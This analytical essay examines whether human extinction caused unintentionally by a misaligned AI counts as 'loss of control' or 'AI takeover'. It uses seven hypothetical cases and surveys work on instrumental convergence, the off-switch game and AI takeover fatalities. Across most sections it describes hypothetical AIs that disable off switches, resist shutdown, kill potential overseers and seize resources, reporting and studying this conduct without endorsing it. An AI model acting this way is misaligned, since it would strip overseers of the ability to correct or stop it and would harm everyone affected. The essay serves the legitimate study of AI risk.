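# Does It Count as Loss of Control if a Misaligned AI Kills Everyone Without Aiming to?

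## The question, the terms and seven test cases

Some people who build and study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill everyone. In many of the scenarios they describe, the AI doesn't have to be hostile. People die because they are in the way, or because of something the AI does for another reason. Specialists disagree about whether either of the two common names for AI catastrophes, "loss of control" and "AI takeover", fits a disaster that no human or AI set out to cause.

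Suppose a company builds an AI to run its factories. The AI keeps expanding production long after anyone wants it to, and over some years it covers the world's farmland with machinery. Everyone starves. The AI never aimed to kill anyone, and the deaths were a side effect of its expansion. This looks a lot like an industrial accident. It might also be a loss of control, because nobody stopped the AI in time, or a takeover, because the AI ended up deciding how the land was used.

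Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar scenario with many machines instead of one. Robots come to do nearly all the work and nearly all the buying, solar panels earn more than crops on the same land, and most of the remaining humans starve. Critch and Tsimerman call this unintentional omnicide, where omnicide means the killing of all or almost all humans. The machines do kill some people deliberately, treating violent protesters as pests, but most of the deaths come from famine and pollution, which nobody meant as weapons.

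### The terms

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend, however much or little damage it does. A chatbot that flatters its users because flattery scored well in training is misaligned, and its engineers can retrain it. *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), argues that an AI far more capable than people would very likely have the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. One can reject that forecast and still use "misaligned" in this sense.

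Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, though official bodies, companies and researchers differ on the exact test. Some mean an AI that works against its overseers (active loss of control). Others also include the slower process in which people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back (passive loss of control). Neither kind has to involve deaths. If a program copied itself onto so many servers that nobody could delete it, people would have lost control of it even if it did nothing else.

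In an AI takeover, the power to decide what happens in the world passes from people to AI systems. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a stricter definition, which covers only misaligned AIs that seize effectively all power. It excludes power that AIs get by trading with humans and mostly keeping their side of the deals. By that definition, the robots in Critch and Tsimerman's story may not have taken over, since they earned their money and, in some countries, stood for election.

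Human extinction means that no living humans remain, whatever the cause. Existential catastrophe, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both extinction and a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says this definition includes a future in which AIs let people keep the solar system but take the billions of other reachable galaxies for themselves, although many people would not call that doom. One reader of the post objected that "existential" ought to mean a threat to existence, as it does when people call a war existential for a country. Another pointed out that Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include the AIs themselves.

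None of these five things guarantees all the others. A terrorist with an obedient AI could cause extinction without any misalignment or takeover. Engineers can catch a misaligned system in testing and delete it with no further consequences. An AI that does exactly what its owners want may still be impossible to stop if the power grid and the food supply depend on it. AIs could also take over and leave people alive. Redwood Research guesses that literal extinction would follow a takeover only about a quarter of the time.

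### Ends, means and side effects

When an AI kills people, the deaths may be an end, a means or a side effect. An end is what the AI wants, a means helps it get something else, and a side effect doesn't help it at all, whether or not the AI foresaw it. A rough test is to imagine that everyone somehow survives the AI's plan unharmed. If their survival is itself a failure for the AI, it was killing as an end. If the survivors now stand in its way because they can shut it down, it was killing as a means. If its plans go just as well as before, the deaths were a side effect. Philosophers and lawyers have more careful accounts of intent, but this test is enough to sort most examples.

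Redwood Research gives three reasons why people might die in a takeover, which follow the same distinctions. Killing many people may make it easier to seize or keep power. Industrial expansion may destroy the human habitat, for instance by boiling the oceans. Or the AI may want people dead. Redwood considers this last possibility unlikely, but not negligible, since people feature so heavily in what AIs learn from.

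The difference affects what could save people. According to an estimate in the same notes, keeping humans alive would delay a vast industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss. But slight concern would do little to restrain an AI that needed people dead to win, or that wanted them dead.

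Real motives might not fit neatly into one category. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI with no interest in humans would have two reasons to destroy them. Living things contain energy it could use, and humans who had built one superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could build another to compete with it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, replied in a comment on the post that killing out of pure indifference was possible but less likely than other scenarios. He thought the most likely scenario was a war between AI systems, in which one side seizes resources from humans because being a few days faster could decide the outcome. In that war, seizing resources is a means to winning, and the resulting deaths look like a side effect.

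Critch and Tsimerman run into the same difficulty. In their example of intentional omnicide by AI, the machines that rule the world finally harvest the biosphere, including people, for building materials and fuel. Critch and Tsimerman class this as intent to kill, even though the machines need the matter and have no use for the deaths as such.

### Seven test cases

Seven imagined events give the competing definitions something fixed to work on.

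1. The AI wants humans gone. Something in its training left it with a preference about people themselves, and a world without them satisfies it. It releases an engineered disease and everyone dies.

2. The AI kills people so that they cannot shut it down or build a rival. It wants to run its factories, and it would have put up with people who posed no threat. It judges that they do pose one, and it kills them all.

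3. The AI knows that people will die from its projects and goes ahead. Its own forecasts show that covering the farmland will end in famine. The deaths gain it nothing, but it will not accept even a short delay to prevent them.

4. The AI kills everyone by a mistake that it did not foresee and would have avoided. It pursues goals that nobody gave it, but it would rather people lived. A chemical from one of its new plants ruins crops all over the world before anyone, the AI included, understands why.

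5. The AI obeys a person who ordered the killing. A member of a small group that wants humanity to end asks for a plague, and the AI designs and spreads it. At every step it does what its user intends.

6. Many AIs and firms, each doing its job, crowd people out until they die. Land, energy and money go to whoever uses them most profitably, which is less and less often a human. No single system plans the result or could prevent it alone.

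7. AI takes power and people live on. AIs run the armies, the industries and the governments, and no human can overrule them. Nobody dies, and daily life may even be comfortable.

The factory AI described at the start belongs in case 3 if it foresaw the famine, and in case 4 if it didn't but would have changed course had it known. An AI that never checked and would not have cared fits neither case well.

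Other classifications already separate some of these cases. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts people who use AI to do harm on purpose (case 5) under malicious use. Case 6 is close to its "AI race" category, which covers competition that drives people to deploy unsafe systems or cede control. Critch and Tsimerman sort by who, if anyone, intended to kill: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. They also borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, so an intention to kill some people makes the whole event intentional if almost everyone dies as a result. An AI that attacked only the engineers able to switch it off, and so started a war that killed everyone, would count as an intentional killer.

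The dispute is mostly about cases 2, 3 and 4, in which one misaligned AI acts on its own and everybody dies. Few people would hesitate to call it loss of control if an AI exterminated humanity because it wanted to. An AI obeying a murderer is usually called misuse, case 6 has no single culprit, and nobody dies in case 7. If only the outcome matters, cases 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent. If deliberate killing is a separate category, case 2 probably belongs in it, case 4 does not, and people will argue about case 3. If the test is whether humans could have stopped the AI, the case descriptions don't give enough information to decide. In case 4, for example, humans may have had a working off switch within reach the whole time.

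### Why the label matters

Two people who bet on an AI takeover need to know whether a planet-wide accident counts as one. Companies with legal duties to prevent loss of control need to know whether those duties cover harm that an AI causes by mistake. Forecasters also need to know which events count. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls the advice of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, to tie a prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. That makes it more important to define the event in advance.

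The public argument of September 2026 shows how rarely people do so. It began when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two colleagues backed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its research on overseeing AI, gave no number and wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes all three statements. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asked which outcomes are similarly bad.

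The figures were then grouped under the name p(doom), the probability of doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports Hubinger's estimate near a 25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". It also quotes Christiano, who expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment methods improve, and who adds that "most people could die" if that happens. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies. Amodei doesn't specify a death toll, and Christiano describes a loss of control that might or might not lead to mass death.

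*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, then lists Amodei at 10–25%, a range that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives for "a catastrophic outcome". It also changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030". Its main complaint, that such numbers are hunches with no data behind them, holds for any definition, but these discrepancies mean that readers can't use its table to compare how worried people are. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is more careful in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he says at the outset that "x-risk" will mean only extinction by AI. Usage varies even among people who follow the subject closely. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count humanity's loss of power as doom.

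Some disagreements remain once the events are clear. Harford reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Hubinger's event is different, but anything that kills everyone also kills a billion people, so the forecasters must also put extinction by then at under 5%, and they really do disagree with Hubinger.

Other disagreements may come down to wording. While a researcher at OpenAI, Joshua Achiam wrote that anyone who gives a chance of 5–10% or more that artificial general intelligence will "immediately and intentionally kill everyone" is not thinking clearly. Achiam accepted in the same sentence, which *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* reproduces, that such AI does pose existential risks. The word "intentionally" excludes the unforeseen mistake of case 4 and, on many readings, the foreseen famine of case 3,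 while "immediately" excludes anything that takes years. Hubinger's sentence has neither word, so Achiam and Hubinger could both be right if most of the danger comes from deaths that the AI does not aim at. Redwood Research's guesses give this some support, since industrial expansion accounts for about 15 of the 25 percentage points it gives to extinction after a takeover.

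## The view that the AI's goal makes no difference

Achiam's word "intentionally" excludes much of what worries people about advanced AI. The best-known argument that AI could kill everyone starts from the claim that it could do so without wanting anyone dead. People who accept that argument tend to say that humans have lost control whenever an AI they cannot direct causes human extinction, whatever the AI was trying to do. On this view, Cases 1, 2 and 3 are the same kind of event.

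In ordinary English, whether people have lost control of a machine depends on what they can do about it, and people who can't stop an AI are equally helpless whatever its motive. A definition that required intent would also depend on facts about the AI's inner workings that may be impossible to check. The most important argument for the view is that if one failure, an AI with great power and goals that nobody intended, leads to all three kinds of killing, then sorting them by motive hides their common cause. That argument relies on a theory called instrumental convergence, which grew out of a few short examples.

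### Atoms, coffee and an anthill

The most famous example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold and, about a week later, has tiny machines that can build almost anything from atoms. It can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, without needing robot armies or blackmail. This kills everyone unless the AI specifically considers how the rearrangement affects living things. Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI would neither hate nor love you, but that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

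The idea predates the slogan. In March 1999, Nick Bostrom argued on a mailing list that if a superintelligence were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could die, unless people had made sure it was ethical. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that moving matter around would be unbearably slow for a mind running a trillion times faster than ours. Brown expected it to leave for somewhere with more useful physics, such as the surface of a neutron star.

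The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the anthill example in October 2015, when a teacher asked him on Reddit how to talk to students about "evil AI". *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answer that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants and still flood an anthill.

The coffee robot comes from *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), a Scientific American article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Russell argues that having any job to finish gives a robot a reason to preserve itself, even if nobody programs a survival instinct into it.

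The killing plays a different role in each of these examples, though people often use them interchangeably. The coffee robot kills as a means, as in case 2. The dam builder kills as a side effect, as in case 3, and the dam would work just as well if all the ants escaped. Yudkowsky's AI is somewhere in between, because it uses the bodies as material. It would lose a little material if everyone survived, but it gains nothing from the deaths themselves. None of the examples describes case 1, in which the AI wants people gone.

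### How different goals lead to the same killings

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these aims, even if their final goals have nothing in common. Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent AI need not care about people.

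One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It doesn't value its own existence, but it will calculate more digits if it is still running next year, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to stop engineers from changing its goal, because an AI that cared about something else would calculate fewer digits. It could work faster with better hardware and algorithms, more energy, and more matter to turn into computers.

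An AI with a modest goal may still seek more resources. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking doesn't interfere with anything else the AI cares about, it has no reason to stop.

Humans matter to such an AI in two ways, as Bostrom writes in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." An AI that acts on the threat falls under case 2, and one that takes the land, water and energy that people live on falls under case 3. Neither needs any feelings about humans, and it makes no difference whether the final goal is pi, paperclips or a factory. An AI calculating pi might even cooperate with people for years while that produced more digits, then turn on them once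 it expected more digits without them.

Bostrom qualified his argument by saying that an AI without easy ways to gather resources may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that other powerful AIs complicate matters in ways that are not fully understood. The incentive to resist shutdown also depends on how engineers set up the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, bypassing the human, propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

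Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the human can tell whether the plan is good and blocks it only if it is bad, asking first is worth 6, because a blocked plan is worth 0 instead of −10. So the robot does best to leave the switch alone. Now suppose the robot is certain the plan is worth 10 and thinks the human will wrongly stop it one time in ten. Asking is then worth 9 and acting at once is worth 10, so the robot bypasses the switch. Deferring to humans is better for the robot only if it is unsure about its objective and the human is reasonably good at judging plans.

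The claim that the goal makes no difference applies only to AIs that have ended up with a goal other than serving people. Which of those other goals an AI has may matter little. But a robot that is trying to serve people, and knows it may be wrong about how, can have a positive reason to keep its off switch.

### The argument from prevention

In MIRI's current account, Bensinger and colleagues write that a misaligned superintelligence would want to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". They say this requires no malice, just as the chess program Stockfish captures pieces without hating them. The superintelligence might take the air, sunlight and food that people need, or kill people before they could build a rival. Or it might be too powerful to see people as a threat, and build so fast that waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

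They also reject the hope that an AI would keep people alive to trade with. Trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking what it wants. They note that when cars replaced horses, people turned the surplus horses into glue. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a list of claims quoted by Caplan (2016), writing that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost for an AI that could use your atoms.

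Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), also at MIRI, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that extinction could come as "an intentional act by the AIs", for instance to stop humans from making competitors, or as a side effect of goals that don't specifically include human survival. They propose an international halt as the remedy for both. Their draft agreement bans training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Such a limit applies before the dangerous system exists, so nobody has to predict how it would kill people.

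A 2023 definition by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also leaves out motive. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". In one of its examples, an AI turns most of the planet into computers to pursue a goal that humans gave it, and "incidentally" destroys humanity. This resembles case 3, and Bengio traces it to a subgoal that the AI sets for itself. In another example, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus to kill much of the population, because humans are the main obstacle. This resembles case 2, and here Bengio also blames instructions that weren't clear enough about what counts as harm.

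The best reason for grouping such cases together is that the same AI could move from one to another without any change in its goals. If the factory AI becomes powerful while people can still shut it down, it has a reason to kill them, and doing so would be case 2. If it waits ten years, until nobody can threaten it, it may simply build over the farmland, which is case 3. An inquiry that treated one as murder and the other as pollution would miss that the same flaw in training caused both, and that correcting it would have prevented both.

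A shared remedy is weaker evidence than a shared cause that events belong together. Scher and colleagues say that the halt they propose would also help against mass unemployment and the misuse of AI by humans, and few people would call mass unemployment a loss of control. So the argument has to rest on a shared cause. Cases 2 and 3 seem to have one, but Case 1 shares it only in part. The AI in Case 1 also has power and a goal that nobody intended, but instrumental convergence doesn't explain why it aims to get rid of people.

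Remedies short of a halt also differ between the cases. Given Redwood Research's estimate of what it would take to spare people, an AI's slight concern for them might save them in case 3 but would do little in case 2. Better security for people, or a credible promise not to shut the AI down, might help in case 2 but would do nothing in case 3. Someone designing safeguards therefore needs to distinguish the cases, even if all three are given the same name.

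### If instrumental convergence is weaker than supposed

All this assumes that powerful AIs with unintended goals would kill people, which several philosophers doubt. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines ways humanity might avoid destruction by extremely powerful AI. In one of these, AIs don't destroy humanity because doing so wouldn't serve their goals. The paper argues against this possibility, and Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025) objects to its argument. Svarc points out that states have long-term goals that conflict with many people's interests, yet this alone is little reason to expect an extremely powerful state to destroy humanity. Svarc argues that anyone predicting destruction should explain how conflict would lead to it.

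Svarc argued that instrumental convergence doesn't supply one, because it doesn't specify how much power an AI would seek or what it would give up to get it. A father needs some power and money to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always pursue more. Predicting extinction requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is the AI's best option *all things considered*, even if doing so destroys humanity. Future AIs might have many goals at once, including wishes to avoid violence or to defer to people.

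In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne said that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires them to be somewhat comparable in power. Humans may have no way to deter an AI vastly stronger than them. The three philosophers were also considering a period of thousands of years, over which they think states do pose a serious risk of extinction.

This reply weakens the comparison with states, but it doesn't provide the mechanism that Svarc asked for. Without deterrence, an AI has one less reason to hold back, but it still needs a reason to attack, or enough indifference to destroy people as a side effect. Cappelen and colleagues accept part of this, and grant that a state that seeks power may still care modestly about foreigners. They add that their argument holds even if instrumental convergence lowers the chance that alignment succeeds by only a few percentage points.

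In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad makes a related criticism of Bostrom's own wording, which moves from the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goal to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains why this step is hard to justify. Agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice all the others for one. To justify the step, one must show both that power would be useful to an AI and that the AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to get it.

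Other work tests how far the thesis holds when we know nothing about an AI's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines choosing an agent's desires at random and finds that rationality would then favour choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom expected, choices that preserve the agent's desires. But Gallow doesn't find that power-seeking is a convergent goal, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even the claim about preserving goals.

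In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also treats the agent's preferences as random, with no outcome favoured in advance, but is more sympathetic to the idea of power as a convergent goal and concludes that it contains some truth. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, no agent does worse by choosing it, and some do better. But many options leave open different things, so an AI choosing between control of the world's shipping and control of its chip factories might prefer either, depending on what it wants. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the theory makes no prediction.

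Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI able to kill everyone on Earth is likely to be in that position, so his result casts more doubt on predictions about weaker systems than on cases 2 and 3. Even in those cases, the argument for catastrophe also requires that the tendency to seek power be hard to train away before anyone deploys the AI, and that the pursuit of power be disastrous for people. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

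Real AIs don't get their goals at random either, and their circumstances might push them towards power or away from it. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AIs might live under hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them and take what they produce. They ask how likely an AI is to seek power and survival, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. An AI that killed everyone because of such conditions would be removing a threat, as in case 2, so strengthening the theory this way does little for case 3.

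These criticisms don't settle whether an extinction that does happen counts as loss of control. If Svarc and Gallow are right, cases 2 and 3 are less likely than MIRI thinks, but an AI that covered the farmland and starved everyone would still have been beyond human control. The criticisms do weaken the argument from prevention, because "goals nobody intended, plus power" is an incomplete description of the cause. Many AIs could fit that description and never hurt anyone, whereas the AIs that kill in cases 2 and 3 also care too little about people to let people get in their way.

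### The unforeseen mistake

The AI in case 4 does care, and it kills people only because nobody understood in time what its chemical would do. A definition based only on behaviour still includes it, as Bengio's does if the AI is autonomous. His post also covers AIs that genocidal humans build or instruct to destroy humanity. That is close to case 5, and most people call it misuse.

The definition in *AI Survival Stories* is wider still. As Svarc reconstructs it, AI destroys humanity if the development of extremely powerful AI is, in some non-trivial way, causally responsible for extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy. That could cover all seven cases, including case 7, in which nobody dies. This breadth makes sense for the paper's purpose of estimating humanity's chances of surviving AI, and Cappelen and colleagues say that different definitions of existential risk suit different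 purposes. But the definition is too wide to determine whether people lost control of a particular system.

The argument from prevention gives little support for including case 4. If engineers had given each AI the goals they intended, the deaths in cases 2 and 3 would very probably not have happened. The deaths in case 4 might have happened anyway, since an obedient AI, or a chemical company with no AI, could have built the same plant for its owners and made the same mistake. Deference to humans wouldn't necessarily have helped either. The robot in the off-switch game benefits from asking because the human knows whether the plan is good. In case 4 the humans didn't know, and they could easily have approved the plan.

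MIRI's own descriptions seem to exclude case 4. Bensinger and colleagues describe an AI "indifferent to human life", and Scher and colleagues attribute the side effects to goals that don't specifically include human survival. Case 4 could still be a loss of control if people had tried to close the plants for some other reason and the AI had refused. They would then have lost control before the first crop failed, regardless of the accident.

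On MIRI's account, an AI that never checked whether its factories would cause a famine, and would not have cared, also belongs with case 3, because it had the same disregard for people. But drawing the line at indifference means that the AI's attitude matters after all. Someone who counts case 3 but not case 4 doesn't need to know whether the AI meant to kill people, but still needs to know whether it would have tried not to.

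## The view that deliberate killing should be counted separately

Some people think an AI that sets out to kill everyone is a different danger from one that kills everyone as a side effect, and that counting them together makes both harder to judge. Their main reasons are that deliberate killing may be much less likely than the other ways AI could end humanity, and that each kind of disaster may need its own precautions, taken by different people.

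### One in a million

Joshua Achiam made the best-known statements of this kind while working on safety research at OpenAI. In September 2024 he became head of the company's mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explains that the team promoted OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit everyone. Soon after his appointment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected Achiam's public statements in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, and Achiam checked a draft for major errors.

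In one of them, Achiam put the chance that everyone will be dead within ten years at one in a million. Mowshowitz takes this to mean by 2032, so the estimate dates from 2022. For the next hundred years, Achiam said only that the chance was "much less than 100%". He added that an extinction in that time could have artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most paid work) "in the causal chain without being an intentional act by AGI". In his example, people ask a helpful, aligned AGI about a scientific problem, and the answer lets them build a superweapon that kills everyone. This is close to case 5, except that the people may not want to hurt anyone.

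When Achiam rejected estimates of 5–10% or more, he was talking about an AGI killing everyone at once and on purpose. But his one-in-a-million figure covers everyone dying by 2032 from any cause, including accidents and wars. The distinction between deliberate and accidental killing therefore can't be the only reason he was so confident about the decade after 2022. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% runs to 2036, so he and Achiam can both be right only if nearly all of that risk falls after 2032.

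Mowshowitz replied that nobody can trust their own reasoning enough to justify an estimate that low. Suppose Achiam allowed a 1% chance that his whole picture of AI was wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction by 2032 if it was. That alone would make the probability one in 10,000, a hundred times Achiam's estimate. Mowshowitz found the estimate less strange once he saw that it excludes a world in which people are still alive in 2032 but can no longer avoid extinction.

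Achiam's undated essay *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety* helps explain his confidence by contrasting two pictures of the future. In the first, everything depends on small choices during a short critical period, and a wrong choice loses everything. In the second, people gradually develop many AIs, sudden shocks mostly cancel out, and the worst outcomes are unlikely. An AI that abruptly kills everyone belongs to the first picture, which Achiam considers about 10% likely. He gives the second about 90%, though he warns that careless decisions about AI could still do a lot of harm.

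His view of the timing seems to have changed since then. In November 2022 he called other people's timelines and probabilities "way, way out of connection to reality". By February 2026 he was OpenAI's chief futurist, and in a talk transcribed in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) he said existing systems were "pretty close" to what people had historically meant by AGI. He called the risks "quite substantial" but gave no new probability of extinction. In August he still thought the biggest changes might arrive gradually, according to the description of the podcast *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026). He may no longer hold the one-in-a-million estimate, but he doesn't seem to have abandoned the view behind it that change would be gradual.

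### Whether dangerous goals are rare

In March 2023 Achiam questioned instrumental convergence, the theory that makes deliberate killing seem likely even if an AI isn't hostile to people. He pointed out that for any goal that specifies only an outcome, such as "there is coffee on the desk", one can write a longer goal that includes the method, such as "there is coffee on the desk because the robot walked to the kitchen, filled a cup and walked back". A robot with the short goal has a reason to disable its off switch, but a robot with the long goal doesn't, because disabling the switch isn't one of the steps it wants to take.

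Every outcome has many possible methods, so the long goals might vastly outnumber the short ones. Achiam considered the possibility that goals leading to power-seeking are a "set of measure zero" among all goals. This would mean that a goal chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them, even though such goals exist, just as a random point on a square has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line. If goals were like that, a small error in training would almost never produce a dangerous one. Achiam complained that nobody knows whether they are, and that people who worry about extinction treat the question as settled.

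Mowshowitz found the suggestion absurd. He wrote that most people spend most of their lives on things they want only for the sake of something else, and he thought existing AI models already did the same when their goals gave them reason to. He also argued that there is market demand for AI agents that can take on vaguely specified tasks. That demand matters more than the number of mathematically possible goals, because it affects which goals companies train for. Someone who could write down every step of the coffee run wouldn't need an AI to plan it. The long goals aren't all harmless either, because the method they include might itself be harmful.

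A month later Achiam gave another reason to doubt that AI would attack people for their resources. Companies are eager to hand decisions over to AI, so it "won't have to take what it is given freely". He thought this made extinction through competition for resources unlikely, but said that accidents or "human evil" could still cause it. Mowshowitz agreed that people would hand over power but drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to a man who had given an AI agent access to his bank account and email. If everyone does that and tells their agent to get more money, the agents will compete, and he expected the harm to come from that competition. Achiam's argument removes much of the AI's motive in case 2 but makes case 6 look more likely.

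Mowshowitz thought it obvious that AI could contribute to an extinction without any intentional act. He noticed that many people care whether there is such an act, but wrote, "I don't see that distinction as important". Yet he also said he would happily accept the level of risk in Achiam's superweapon example, because people there otherwise have things under control. He treats that example as a lesser danger than a misaligned AI. Achiam would also treat the two separately, but Mowshowitz's reason is human control rather than the AI's intent.

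One reader of the LessWrong copy of the post suggested instead asking Achiam for the probability of a "violent misaligned AI takeover", meaning one in which many people die or are harmed. That wording doesn't require anyone to decide whether the AI meant to kill or whether everyone dies. The reader thought such a takeover probably wouldn't kill everyone but had a high chance of killing billions.

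### Who meant to kill

Critch and Tsimerman also separate deliberate from accidental killing, but their aim is to list all the ways AI could lead to omnicide. They order their intentional categories as states, institutions, individuals and AI, and place an event that fits several in the earliest one, so human intent takes priority over an AI's.

On this view, cases 1 and 2 are intentional omnicide by AI. Case 5 is omnicide by individuals, even though an AI designs and spreads the plague. Cases 3, 4 and 6 are unintentional, and case 7 is not on the list because nobody dies. This separates cases 2 and 3, which MIRI groups together. It also puts an AI that knew about the famine and went ahead in the same category as an AI that made an honest mistake. In Critch and Tsimerman's own famine story, many people accept the deaths as an "inevitable unintended side effect of industrial progress", so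 foreseeing deaths isn't enough to make them intentional.

The list also leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. Critch and Tsimerman say that killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. An AI that secretly made everyone infertile because it wanted humanity gone would have the same aim as the AI in case 1 and would achieve it, but it wouldn't have committed omnicide.

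The intentional categories are much larger than they first appear because of the rule of transferred intent, which counts the deaths of almost everyone as intentional even if the killer meant to kill only a few people. Under the same doctrine in criminal law, someone who shoots at one person and kills another is usually guilty of murder.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, governments program fleets of drones with "red lines" and automatic counterattacks. One small violation triggers a response that crosses another line, and so on, until a world war kills almost everybody. In their story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal disease and keeps the vaccine to protect its staff and to bargain with. The bargaining fails and most humans die. No government wanted the first outcome, and the company wanted safety more than it wanted anyone dead,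 but both events are intentional omnicides because in each case someone intended to kill other people.

Achiam's phrase "intentionally kill everyone" is much narrower than intentional omnicide in Critch and Tsimerman's sense. Most people who heard the phrase would not think of a drone war that nobody wanted. Someone who expects such a war could therefore predict a high chance of intentional omnicide in Critch and Tsimerman's sense and still agree with Achiam.

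### Starving people and harvesting them

The rule of transferred intent creates a problem in the famine story, where the machines kill protesters who are trying to regain control of the political system. If the protesters could have won, killing them helped cause the famine, and the rule would make all the later deaths intentional. If they had no chance, the famine remains unintentional. They probably had little chance, since the robots greatly outnumber them. But it is odd for the classification of billions of deaths to depend on whether a revolt could have succeeded.

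The line between starving people and harvesting them is even harder to defend. Machines that harvest people and machines that cover the farmland with solar panels are both trying to keep their economy going, and neither gains anything from the deaths themselves. The cases do differ, because nobody can turn a person into fuel without killing them, whereas people who lose their farmland could survive if food came from somewhere else. But by this standard, an AI that strips the carbon from all the soil on Earth commits unintentional omnicide, and it becomes an intentional killer if it also takes the carbon in people's bodies, even though its attitude to people may be exactly the same.

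Before the harvest in the harvest story, humans who accept AI rule fight a world war against humans who reject it and win with the AIs' help, and a large portion of humanity dies. If that victory made the harvest possible, the intent to kill was partly human, and human intent comes before AI intent on the list. Critch and Tsimerman still classify the event under AI because no human intended to kill everyone. Yet no human intended to kill everyone in their story about states either, and there the intent to kill some people was enough.

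### Intent and accountability

Critch had already written a broader taxonomy with Stuart Russell. *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The method resembles fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and divide up all the ways it could happen. Critch and Russell warn that covering every possibility isn't enough, since sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would do that too. They argue that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or helpful interventions.

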